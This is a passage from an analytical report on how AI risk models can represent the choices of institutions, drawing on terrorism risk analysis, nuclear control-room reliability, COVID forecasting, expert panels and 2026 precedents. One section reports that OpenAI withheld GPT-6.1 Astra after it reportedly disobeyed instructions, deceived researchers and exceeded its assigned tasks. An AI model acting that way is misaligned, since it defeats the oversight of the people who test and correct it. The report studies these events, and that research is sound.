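This is a good answer for a forecast, since any probability depends on conditions. It is less convincing for comparing twenty possible defences, because experts would have to imagine the attackers' response to each one separately, and nothing would keep their answers consistent. Using Carlsmith's probability tree to test a licensing law raises the same difficulty.

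Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Steven Bennett managed the assessment at DHS, and Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, had developed the terrorist decision tree that the committee proposed as an alternative.

### When the attacker knows more

Gerald Brown, another member of the committee, and a colleague replied to the defence in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011). They first consider an attacker who has seen experts' ranking of five attacks from most to least likely. This attacker avoids the top two, which the government has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which seem unlikely to succeed, and chooses the one in the middle. As a result, the attacks that the experts considered most likely never happen. A different attacker, with no idea what will work, might choose whatever the experts rate most likely to succeed.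 Any ranking would then be self-fulfilling, even one from a random number generator.

Their main example doesn't require a leak. An attacker can choose between attack A, with a 30% chance of success, and attack B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can guard one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or guard both lightly, which cuts the deaths at each to 200,000.

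If the attacker can't find out in advance whether B will work, they seem certain to choose it, so the defender should guard B. If they can find out, there is a 40% chance they learn that B won't work and try A instead. Guarding B then saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while guarding both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). The table extends the source's figures to the expected deaths that remain under each defence.

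| What the attacker learns before choosing | Guard A | Guard B | Guard both lightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes the choice | 600,000 | **60,000** | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 612,000 | 180,000 | **144,000** |
| Whether each will work (prefers A if both will) | 450,000 | 342,000 | **144,000** |

The attacker's goal is the same in every row, so a defender who knew that goal could still choose the wrong defence. In an influence diagram, the rows would differ only in the informational arrows into the attacker's decision node. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who doesn't know which row applies minimise the worst expected loss, which here means guarding both targets.

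Another of their examples uses invented records of past attacks.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

In the bottom row, A looks more dangerous than B only because elite attackers usually attempt it. A defender who sees only that row concludes that A is about four times as likely to succeed as B and strengthens the defences against A. If the new defences lead attackers to switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. In a reply to Ezell and colleagues, Brown and Cox use this example to argue that asking analysts to allow for what terrorists know can be "worse than useless" if the terrorists know something the analysts don't.

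The example supports decision nodes less than it first appears to. The defender's mistake was to leave out the attackers' skill, and a modeller can leave out a variable in any kind of model. A probability table that included skill would have avoided the mistake. A model that assumed elite attackers always choose the attack most likely to succeed would have predicted B, but in these records they nearly always chose A.

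Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, compared the standard treatment of uncertain hazards with a model in which defender and attacker respond to each other. Parnell concluded that treating attackers' decisions as hazards "can provide a different risk ranking and may underestimate the risk" (Newswise press release, *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, 2009). Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism*, applied event trees, Bayesian networks, influence diagrams, game theory and several combined methods to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found it hard for experts to judge directly how likely each attack was, especially when the attacker adapts to the defence. Methods such as adversarial risk analysis, which works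 out an opponent's likely choices from its goals and information, split this judgement into simpler ones and showed how the risk changed with the defences.

Merrick and Parnell, like Brown and Cox, used illustrative problems rather than a record of real attacks. Their work therefore supports the claim that modelling choices explicitly can change the ranking of policies, but not that the new ranking is more accurate.

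The ranking result applies directly to models of AI misuse, where the attackers are the same kind of people. It also applies to AI developers, because they can see a new law or test and adapt to it. But a developer doesn't want to cause as much damage as possible, so assuming the worst response would exaggerate the danger from most companies. Regulators can also ask developers about their plans, though the developers may have reasons to give slightly misleading answers.

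### Operators in a nuclear control room

Human reliability analysis estimates how often plant operators will fail at a particular task, such as finding and isolating a leak. Engineers add this estimate to the plant's fault trees and event trees alongside the failure rates of pumps and valves.

The analyst starts with a basic error probability for that type of task and adjusts it for performance-shaping factors, the conditions that make mistakes more or less likely. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, list training, workload, team communication and the quality of written procedures among them. In a common version, each factor has a multiplier:

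P(error) = P₀ × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

where P₀ is the basic probability and the m's are the multipliers. Suppose a diagnosis goes wrong 1% of the time under normal conditions. If high stress multiplies the chance of error by 5 and poor procedures multiply it by 2, the probability is 10%.

With enough bad conditions, the formula gives a probability above 100%. For example, multipliers of 5, 5 and 10 would raise the 1% to 250%. Analysts can avoid this by multiplying the odds instead, which turns the formula into a logistic function and gives 72%.

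An operator's response is a conditional response node without payoffs. Payoffs are seldom needed because operators and owners both want to prevent an accident. What is uncertain is whether the operators will manage to do what everyone agrees they should.

Xiao and colleagues describe how the methods developed. Early methods, such as the technique for human error rate prediction, treated behaviour as largely independent of context. A second generation added performance-shaping factors and ideas from psychology but relied heavily on expert judgement. The newest methods, including one from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, represent how operators perceive a problem, understand it and decide what to do.

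Two large projects compared the predictions of such methods with the performance of real crews. In the International HRA Empirical Study, teams of analysts predicted, without seeing the results, how crews would handle two accidents in a simulator at Halden in Norway: a burst tube in a steam generator and a loss of the water that feeds the steam generators. Each accident had an easier and a harder version, and as many as 14 crews took part. The study found weaknesses in every method.

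A later project, the US HRA Empirical Study, used a simulator at an American plant. More than one team applied each method, so the researchers could separate the method's effect from the analyst's. Teams that used the same method on the same accident sometimes reached noticeably different results because they made different assumptions about what the crews would find difficult.

For example, two analysts might begin with the same 1% error probability. One expects the crew to be under moderate stress, with a multiplier of 2, and finds nothing wrong with the procedures. The other expects severe stress and finds the procedures confusing, with a multiplier of 5 for each. Applying these multipliers to the odds of error gives estimates of about 2% and 20%, although both analysts have followed the method correctly.

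Simulator studies are better at showing which tasks are difficult than at checking small probabilities. If all 14 crews complete a task, the true failure rate could be as high as 19% (at 95% confidence), so the result is consistent with both a prediction of 1 failure in 10 and a prediction of 1 in 1,000.

Xiao and colleagues studied 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants between 2021 and 2025, looking for departures from procedure and problems with the digital displays. About 43% of the events involved a display problem, such as a confusing layout or a label that did not match the wording of the procedure. The odds that operators had departed from procedure were 2.35 times as high when there was a display problem. Earlier methods usually treat displays and procedures as separate factors. Xiao and colleagues argue that analysts should consider them together, because operators can misapply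 a correct procedure if the screen contradicts it.

Their odds ratio of 2.35 is a smaller effect than it sounds. If operators departed from procedure in half of the events without a display problem, it would imply that they did so in 70% of the events with one, which is well short of double. With only 59 events, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 6.6 at its narrowest, so there may be no effect. The records also leave out every occasion on which operators coped with a confusing screen. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that near misses are probably missing, and present their analysis as evidence about how such errors happen, not as a causal estimate for all plants. In a follow-up simulator experiment, confusion about what a display meant accounted for 27% of the errors caused by the interface.

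Human reliability analysis carries over best to the staff who monitor AI systems. Several loss scenarios in Carlucci and colleagues' study, such as a warning missed among routine alerts, resemble control-room errors. An AI company could run drills in which successive shifts try to find and shut down a simulated runaway agent, and record how many succeed and how long they take.

Everyone can agree that operators who fail to isolate a leak have made a mistake. But a company's board that releases a model after an ambiguous test may have understood the danger and accepted it for profit, and a method that estimates errors doesn't account for that choice.

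### People who react to deaths

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some models predicted millions of deaths in the United States within months, while others predicted that the pandemic would end by May 2020. Many epidemic models are SEIR models, which divide the population into people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious or removed (recovered or dead). In a simple version, an infectious person passes on the virus at a constant rate. In reality, the rate changes as people stay at home when deaths rise and go out again when deaths fall, and as governments impose and lift restrictions.

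The difference grows with time. If deaths are rising by 20% a week and nobody reacts, they double in four weeks and are 38 times as high after twenty. A model that ignores people's reactions can therefore be fairly accurate a month ahead but very inaccurate several months ahead.

*Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) tested which features of a model are associated with accurate forecasts. It used 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths from 61 models, submitted to a US government repository between April 2020 and March 2021. The forecasts covered 57 places, including the country as a whole, and were for one to twenty weeks ahead.

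On average, accuracy fell by 8% for each additional week. Models that fitted curves to past data did better at first than SEIR models that ran forward from old starting values, but worse after four or five weeks. The most accurate on average, at both short and long range, were SEIR-type models that modellers reset to match the latest data before each forecast.

These forecasts couldn't provide a proper test of behaviour, because only one of the 61 models included a response that depended on the model's own predicted deaths. That model imposed restrictions when deaths reached 8 per million people per day. *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* also reports that only one model for forecasting deaths explicitly assumed that policy would change as the pandemic got worse.

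Rahmandad and colleagues therefore built a small model of their own, SEIRb, in which the rate of transmission depends on recent deaths:

β = β₀ × w / (1 + αf′)^γ

Here β₀ is the transmission rate without precautions, w adjusts for the weather, and f′ is the perceived death rate, which lags behind the true rate. The parameters α and γ determine how strongly people respond. The lag can be longer when deaths are falling than when they are rising, since people may be quicker to take precautions than to drop them.

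Suppose each infected person would infect 2.5 others without precautions, and γ is 1. When αf′ reaches 1.5, the number falls to 1 and the epidemic stops growing. If deaths then decline, people relax their precautions, the number rises above 1 and another wave begins. The model can therefore produce repeated waves without the timing of government action as an input.

The researchers removed one feature at a time to find out how much each contributed. Each version of the model made forecasts on 46 dates for 53 states and territories, which gave 46,116 comparisons with the actual number of deaths. The benchmark was the median of all the models' forecasts, which is usually hard to beat.

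The full SEIRb model beat the benchmark, but without the behavioural response it did significantly worse than the benchmark and worse than most of the individual models in the repository. No other feature made as much difference. Resetting the model to the latest data helped noticeably only for the first eight weeks, and weather helped mainly at longer range. Beyond five weeks, SEIRb ranked second among all the models, even though it left out age, travel, hospitals and vaccination.

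This is the clearest evidence in any of the three fields that modelling a human response can improve forecasts. There are several reasons not to take the size of the improvement at face value:

- Rahmandad and colleagues built SEIRb after the events it forecasts. They gave it only data from before each forecast date, but they already knew that the pandemic had come in waves.
- The states' epidemics were connected, so the 46,116 comparisons are far from independent. A model that happened to get the peak in autumn 2020 right would score well in many states at once.
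- The data end before vaccination and the Delta variant had much effect on deaths.
- The version without a behavioural response is a weak opponent, because it has no other way to slow the spread when people become careful.

One of the best long-range models in the repository had no such feedback. It estimated past transmission from data on government policies and people's movements, and then extrapolated. Modellers can apparently forecast almost as well by estimating the response outside the model, at least while the response follows a familiar pattern.

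An even simpler method, forecasting that deaths would stay at their latest level, beat many of the models. Rahmandad and colleagues explain that people's reactions tend to push the number of new infections per case back towards 1, the level at which deaths stay roughly constant. The simple forecast therefore captured the usual result of these reactions without modelling them. In the same way, a fixed probability in an AI risk model can be a reasonable forecast without helping us predict what would happen under a new policy.

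Other studies of the pandemic also suggest that models are less accurate when they ignore how people react. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reports that some transmission models, including one from Imperial College London, substantially overestimated the spread even within four weeks, probably because individuals and governments reacted. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* examines how standard models that leave out such reactions misestimate both how easily a disease spreads and how many people it will infect.

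A model of AI risk could contain a similar error. In the invented example, a developer that withholds flagged models has a 0.8% risk per model. Suppose the harm were a serious accident instead of a catastrophe, so that analysts could count cases. An analyst who knew that 20% of models were misaligned, but assumed that the developer released them all, would conclude that a released misaligned model has a 4% chance of causing an accident, when the true figure is 10%. The analyst would attribute the effect of the developer's caution to the technology, and would underestimate the risk if the developer became less cautious.

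Forecasts can also change the behaviour they predict. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* distinguishes forecasts of what will happen from projections, which describe what would happen under different human choices. An alarming forecast may turn out to be wrong because it persuades people to stay at home. Brown and Cox's self-defeating ranking works the same way, except that the terrorist is trying to cause the harm rather than avoid it.

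### Choices that seldom repeat

The nuclear and epidemic models that researchers have tested against outcomes use conditional response nodes. Rahmandad and colleagues chose a behavioural formula over a rational one and fitted it to each state's record of deaths and cases, so they did not have to specify what the public wanted. Their success supports making the human response depend on other variables in the model, but it is not evidence that decision nodes forecast well.

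It also depended on plentiful data. Millions of people decided every day how careful to be, and the results appeared in the death figures within weeks. Rahmandad and colleagues found that comparisons based on dozens of forecasts could be misleading and that reliable conclusions required thousands. Control-room crews provide less data, but they can face the same simulated accident repeatedly.

There is almost no data on how a cabinet or a laboratory's board decides what to do about a misaligned AI. Suppose a board has faced five serious warnings and withheld the model twice. A 95% confidence interval for its chance of withholding the next one runs from 5% to 85%, even if the board made all five decisions under the same conditions. The conditions probably differed, because the evidence, the competition and some of the board's members would have changed between decisions. A modeller therefore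 couldn't infer from only five decisions how the board responds to each factor.

Smaller AI failures might provide some of the missing evidence. The public responded to COVID-19 because deaths were visible and came before the worst of the epidemic. A model of AI risk could include a similar public response to smaller failures, but modellers would have to extrapolate from minor incidents to a danger far outside the range of their data.

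Without repeated data, Brown and Cox's method of minimising the worst expected loss may be more useful than a precise forecast. In the invented example, an order to withhold flagged models gives a risk of 0.8% whether the developer's benefit-to-loss ratio is 0.03 or 0.08. The better test gives a risk of 0.2% at the first ratio and 2% at the second. A regulator that can choose only one of them, and has no idea which ratio applies, should choose the order. The test would have the lower expected risk only if the regulator were more than two-thirds confident that the ratio was 0.03.

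## Where could the numbers for an institution's choice come from?

There have been few decisions about dangerous AI to learn from, so modellers usually ask experts or forecasters for estimates. They could also run games in which people act out a crisis, ask language models, or study the few real decisions closely.

### Forecasting the response

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out which future events would most change people's estimates of AI risk. Its study *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) is about simplified Bayesian networks called conditional trees. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. For each of the most promising questions, small groups of superforecasters and experts estimated how likely the event was, and how likely AI would be to cause human extinction by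 2100 if it happened.

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction its answer would remove on average:

score = [H(U) − P(c) × H(U | c) − P(not c) × H(U | not c)] / H(U)

where U is extinction, c is the event, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the outcome is certain. They call this value of information, but it measures a change in belief and doesn't involve a decision. For example, one superforecaster gave only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections or housing by 2030. If it happened, though, this person's estimate of the risk of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%, which gives the question a score of 25%.

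Several of the questions concern what people do.

| Event | Probability (superforecasters) | Score (superforecasters) | Score (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the danger | 6% | 6.34% | Not asked |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power | 38% | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Heavy investment in AI, while alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 38% | 0.54% | 10.19% |
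| Charitable giving collapses, or corruption or autocracy rises sharply | 31% | 0.26% | 0.25% |
| Restrictions on computing power | – | 0.13% | Not asked |

The ranking is weak evidence. At most eight superforecasters and six experts answered each question, and none of the differences between questions was statistically significant. The top score depends largely on one person's strong opinion.

Even with a larger sample, a modeller could not get a probability for the response from the first question, because it combines the response with the disaster. The 6% could mean a 10% chance of the disaster and a 60% chance that the response fails, or a 30% chance of the disaster and a 20% chance of failure. Questions about responses are also hard to write. The expert who suggested the event with the bank accounts specified that the response would be inadequate, but the final question covers only the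 harm.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 moved from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and from 25% to 20% among the concerned. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides together, but one of the best they found would close only about 5% of the gap in expectation. One lasting disagreement was over how well society would respond to dangerous AI. A response node represents this, so an average of the two groups' forecasts would hide the disagreement.

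*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's largest source of regular forecasts, a panel of 339 experts. In a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median forecasts of 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034 for the same event.

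A modeller who uses these figures has to keep the exact definition. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. The 50% would be the wrong figure for a node called "a government restricts an AI system", since that event had already happened. The MTAIR team planned its card-sorting interviews to catch misunderstandings of this kind.

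The panel's reasons may be as useful as its numbers. Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and forecasters who expected an early restriction took this as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. Those who expected a late one argued that governments don't need to act if companies restrain themselves. If the second group is right, a modeller should draw an arrow from the company's decision to the government's, with company restraint making government action less likely.

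The panel also gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. To fill in a conditional response node, a modeller would need forecasts of how likely governments are to restrict AI if such an event happens and if it doesn't.

Forecasters' record on AI is mixed. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, and that AI then did so. Political forecasts may be harder still. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report. Kokotajlo's technical predictions held up, including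 the shift from chatbots to agents, but most of his political and cultural ones did not, so a good record on AI capabilities is a poor reason to trust someone's forecast of what a government will do.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a policy's effect

On average, the superforecasters would think extinction 2.4 times as likely if developers shut down a power-seeking AI system, even though most safety researchers would want developers to do this. The shutdown would be evidence that AI systems do seek power, and this evidence outweighs any reassurance from the developers' response.

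The same thing can happen with a policy, because governments are more likely to adopt strict policies when the danger is greater. In an invented example, AI is dangerous in half of possible worlds and fairly safe in the other half. A restriction on releases lowers the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% in the dangerous worlds and from 2% to 1% in the safe ones. Governments impose it in 80% of the dangerous worlds and 20% of the safe ones.

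A perfectly accurate forecaster would give an 8.2% risk if governments impose the restriction (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%) and a 5.6% risk if they don't (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2%). The restriction seems to make things worse. To find its real effect, the modeller has to keep the mix of worlds the same:

P(catastrophe | do(restriction)) = Σ P(world) × P(catastrophe | restriction, world)

This gives 5.5% with the restriction and 11% without it.

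The two effects can also cancel out. If governments imposed the restriction in 70% of the dangerous worlds and 30% of the safe ones, the conditional forecasts would be 7.3% and 7.4%, and the question would look almost worthless. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, so the low score for restrictions on computing power is hard to interpret. The superforecasters may have thought that the restrictions would achieve little, or that they would work but governments would impose them mainly in dangerous worlds.

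Alexander suggests getting closer to a causal answer by adding more conditions. A forecaster could estimate the risk with and without the restriction for each level of danger, each state of the economy and so on. Ten yes-or-no conditions would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for people to forecast but feasible for AI forecasters. The modeller must leave out conditions that the policy changes. If a law works by preventing dangerous releases, for example, holding the number of dangerous releases constant would hide its effect.

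Some surveys do include questions about policies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 under different AI capabilities and safeguards. Respondents to such a survey need to know why the safeguard exists in the scenario, because the risk is higher if governments adopted it after a near miss than if they adopted it for an unrelated reason.

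The ordinary conditional probability is still the right one for someone who only wants a forecast, such as an insurer.

A conditional forecast may already include a response that the modeller plans to add separately. The 2026 panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Forecasters explained that rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, so the 5% already includes the effect of a weaker response. Adding a separate node for slow regulators would count their slowness twice.

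### Many narrow questions or one direct question

SaferAI asked nine cybersecurity experts narrow questions for one of its models of AI misuse. A typical question was how likely a certain kind of attacker was to complete one step of an attack with help from an AI that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. In a 2026 exchange with the SaferAI team, a critic argued that experts would do better if someone described a particular AI to them and asked how much damage it would cause in a year.

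The critic's main reason was that multiplying narrow estimates leaves out how people react. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, heavy losses lead defenders to spend more on security, and a company or government might intervene drastically if the damage were about to get very large. Experts can allow for this when they estimate the total. The critic also distrusted experts' agreement on narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and a model designed by the organisers hides that disagreement.

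SaferAI replied that its experts had found narrow questions easier to reason about. Some older research had also found that splitting a question into parts improves estimates, though the team wasn't sure this applied to its own case. It worried that experts who were asked for a total would each imagine a different scenario. It also wanted to know where the risk comes from so it could advise on which safeguards to improve. The team said that adding the missing links between factors would require more estimates from experts, and that poor estimates might do more harm than good.

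The SaferAI team acknowledged that it didn't know whether the better answers people give to narrow questions still lead to a better estimate once they are combined. When superforecasters considered Carlsmith's premises, their direct estimate was five times the product of their medians for the premises. The two methods can therefore give very different results, but this comparison doesn't show which result is more accurate.

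For an institution's choice, the critic is probably right about forecasts, because a list of technical steps omits events like drastic government intervention. But a single estimate of the total doesn't show what would happen if the government became less likely to intervene, which someone comparing policies needs to know.

A modeller can ask experts both kinds of question and investigate any difference. Suppose their narrow estimates imply $10 billion of damage a year, but the same experts say $4 billion when asked directly. If they explain that the government would step in before losses reached $10 billion, the modeller has learned that the model needs a node for the government and roughly how much that node should lower the damage estimate.

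### Crisis games

In a tabletop exercise, people play officials or company leaders in an imagined crisis. The organisers give them news in stages, and they discuss what to do. In a war game, opposing teams make moves and a referee decides the results. Scenario workshops are similar but less structured. At the workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios*, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed several possible futures for AI.

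These exercises are most useful for drawing the diagram, before anyone adds numbers. Players may think of an option the modeller left out, such as quietly asking a rival company to pause. The information they ask for shows which arrows should run into the decision node. The order in which they act shows how the decisions should be ordered. For example, if the players representing a regulator always wait for the company's own report before they act, the model should place the regulator's decision after the company's decision.

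Counting outcomes across a few games gives only a rough estimate of how likely a choice is. If the players shut down a dangerous AI system in four of five games, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of a shutdown would run from 28% to 99%, even if the games were a random sample of real crises. Having more players in each game doesn't increase the sample size, because thirty people who reach one decision together count as one observation.

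Running more games would not solve the problem, because the organisers choose the crises. In an invented example, players shut the system down 90% of the time when the evidence is clear and 20% of the time when it is ambiguous. Organisers prefer dramatic scenarios, so the evidence is clear in 80% of the games, and the players shut the system down in 76% of them. If only 20% of real crises had clear evidence, the same people would shut it down 34% of the time. Real officials would also risk their careers and their companies' money, whereas players usually risk nothing.

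Comparisons between games are more reliable than totals. Organisers could run one scenario with many groups, choosing at random which groups see a test result directly and which hear about it from a manager. A difference between the groups would then be an effect of how they received the information. However, organisers would need about 40 games of each version to have a good chance of detecting a rise in shutdowns from 40% to 70%. Researchers can manage this with simple games, such as the AI race experiment with 338 players, but could hardly do so with day-long exercises for senior officials.

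Computer games avoid this limit. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to test forecasts by AI. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on as many times as they like, then compare the forecast with the true causal effect. This can show whether a forecaster who is good at ordinary questions is also good at causal ones, though not how a company's board would behave.

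People can also combine scenarios with forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, held a two-day workshop where its professional forecasters and outside experts used both methods to evaluate policies for reducing AI risk. Combining them is sensible because writing a scenario can suggest what an institution might do, and forecasters can then estimate how likely that is.

### Language models in place of people

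Experts soon tire of supplying the dozens of probabilities that a response node can need, but fatigue isn't a problem for language models. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested them as a replacement for the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own. The language models took minutes instead of months. In one comparison, their estimates were closer to a human panel's than two human panels' estimates were to each other.

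This is encouraging, but two human panels can disagree widely, and a language model that agrees with experts will share their mistakes. In SaferAI's own comparison, language models roughly matched its experts on probabilities but gave more conservative estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage.

Language models also forecast AI risk directly. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. Each model does its own research on the web and gives its reasons, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the models' median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 6%, three times the human experts' 2%. The individual forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so for a modeller who used only one language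 model, the choice of model could change the result by a factor of five.

The best AI forecasters now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But a response node depends on conditional questions, and Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on these when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI had improved since then but was still behind the best human forecasters.

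Using more language models may not help much, because they learn from similar text and can make the same errors. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.6 (an invented figure), an average of four is about as reliable as an average of 1.4 independent forecasters, and an average of a hundred is about as reliable as 1.7. The dashboard launched with four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. A modeller who asked them whether a leading developer would withhold a dangerous system would often be asking a model about the company that trained it.

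These studies use language models in place of people who estimate risks. Using one to simulate a company's board is harder to justify, because a board weighs its own revenue, its legal position and its members' careers, and keeps much of this private. A language model can describe how a sensible board would act but may have little information about how a particular board does act. It is safer to use its answers as a list of possible responses to discuss with people who have served on such boards.

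### Precedents from 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had fallen short on safety. This decision is a real example of the choice at the centre of the developer model in earlier sections. The table shows what a modeller could record about the decision, using details from Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

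| What to record | GPT-6.1 Astra | What a modeller would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence seen | In internal tests, the model reportedly disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks | How often this happened, and how much OpenAI would have accepted |
| Who decided | OpenAI | The person or committee with the final say, and any objections |
| Pressure at the time | A planned October launch, soon after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models | The revenue at stake and what OpenAI knew of its rivals' plans |
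| Cases where nothing was done | – | Every model that OpenAI released after similar results |

The last row matters most if the modeller wants a probability. Suppose a company gets 100 worrying test results and withholds the model after 20 of them. The public hears about 80% of the withheld models, because the company has to explain a cancelled launch, but only 10% of the cases in which it went ahead. The public record then contains 16 models withheld and 8 released, and the company appears to withhold models 67% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. In general,

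odds in the record = true odds × (share of withheld cases made public / share of released cases made public)

The record of precedents could also be biased in the other direction, toward releases. If a company drops a model before announcing it, outsiders may never hear of it, whereas a release that causes an accident becomes famous. A modeller who doesn't know what share of dropped models and what share of releases become public can't correct for this bias, however many precedents the record contains.

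A single precedent can still be evidence of what the developer wants. If the developer in the invented example withheld a model that it thought had a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe, its benefit-to-loss ratio for that model must have been below 0.06. An analyst could use this to narrow the range of ratios in an adversarial risk analysis.

But the ratio applies only to that model at that moment. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so by waiting it was giving up GPT-6.1's advantage over Astra, not its whole business. That advantage may have been large, since GPT-6.1 was expected to be a major improvement, but a company with nothing else to sell would have had more to lose. OpenAI's decision is therefore weak evidence about what a developer would do if it had fallen behind its rivals.

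Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos and the US order of June 12 are precedents too, but a modeller should not combine the three into one success rate. Two were companies' decisions about their own products before release, while the US order was a government's decision about another organisation's products after release. The decision-makers had different powers and different things to lose.

A company could provide a usable record by deciding in advance which test results count as worrying, then writing down each one with the decision that followed, including every decision to go ahead. An outside auditor could publish the totals without revealing anything about the models. Even ten such cases would give a modeller a figure for how often the company released a model despite a warning, which news reports can't provide.

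## What does explicit modelling of choice cost?

An explicit model of an institution can need hundreds of numbers, whereas ten recorded decisions might be enough to estimate one probability roughly. The model also needs assumptions about how the institution reacts over time, how consistently it follows its goals, and whether the forecast will change what it does.

### Size

If a yes-or-no response depends on eight yes-or-no inputs, a full table needs a probability for each of the 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs. At five minutes per probability, an expert would take more than 21 hours to fill it in. A noisy-OR, a formula in which any one input might be enough to make the institution act, needs only about nine numbers, one for each input and one for the chance that the institution acts for a reason outside the model.

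The short formula can be badly wrong. Suppose a board acts on a single warning 10% of the time, but acts 90% of the time when two arrive together. A noisy-OR with the correct 10% for each warning gives only a 19% chance that the board acts on two. A sensible compromise is to start with the formula and ask experts only about the combinations they think it would get wrong.

Errors in the numbers also tend to be related. An expert who overestimates a company's caution in one situation will probably overestimate it in others. In their 2026 report on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters have 45. A table with 256 entries has 32,640 such pairs. Most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified.

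Decision nodes have a different problem, which is that the number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of observations. The developer in the invented example had one test result and two actions, which gave four policies. An agent with four yes-or-no observations can face 16 situations, and a policy assigns one of two actions to each, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies. A fifth observation raises the number to about 4.3 billion.

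An agent with a single decision doesn't have to compare all 65,536 policies. It can find the better action in each of the 16 situations separately, which takes only 32 calculations of expected utility. But this shortcut fails if the best action depends on another agent's policy. Two developers with 65,536 policies each have 4.3 billion pairs of policies, and any pair might be an equilibrium. The modeller can sometimes divide the game into smaller parts, using Koller and Milch's test of which decisions are relevant to which. The modeller can also remove informational arrows. A board that sees only a summary rating of "high" or "low" faces two situations instead of 16, and this may be closer to how boards work.

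### Reactions over time

Bayesian networks and influence diagrams can't contain loops, so a modeller can't simply draw arrows from accidents to laws, from laws to releases and from releases back to accidents.

A time-sliced network avoids the loop by including a copy of every variable for each period. An arrow runs from this year's accident to next year's law, and another from next year's law to next year's releases. Since no arrow points backward in time, the network has no loops. Its probabilities multiply from one period to the next:

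P(x₀, x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₀) × P(x₁ | x₀) × … × P(x_T | x_T₋₁)

where xₜ stands for the values of all the variables in period t.

Suppose the chance of a serious accident is 20% a year under a lax law and 5% under a strict one. An accident always leads to a strict law the following year. After a year without an accident, a strict law has a 25% chance of lapsing. In the long run, the law is lax in 54% of years and the average chance of an accident is 13% a year.

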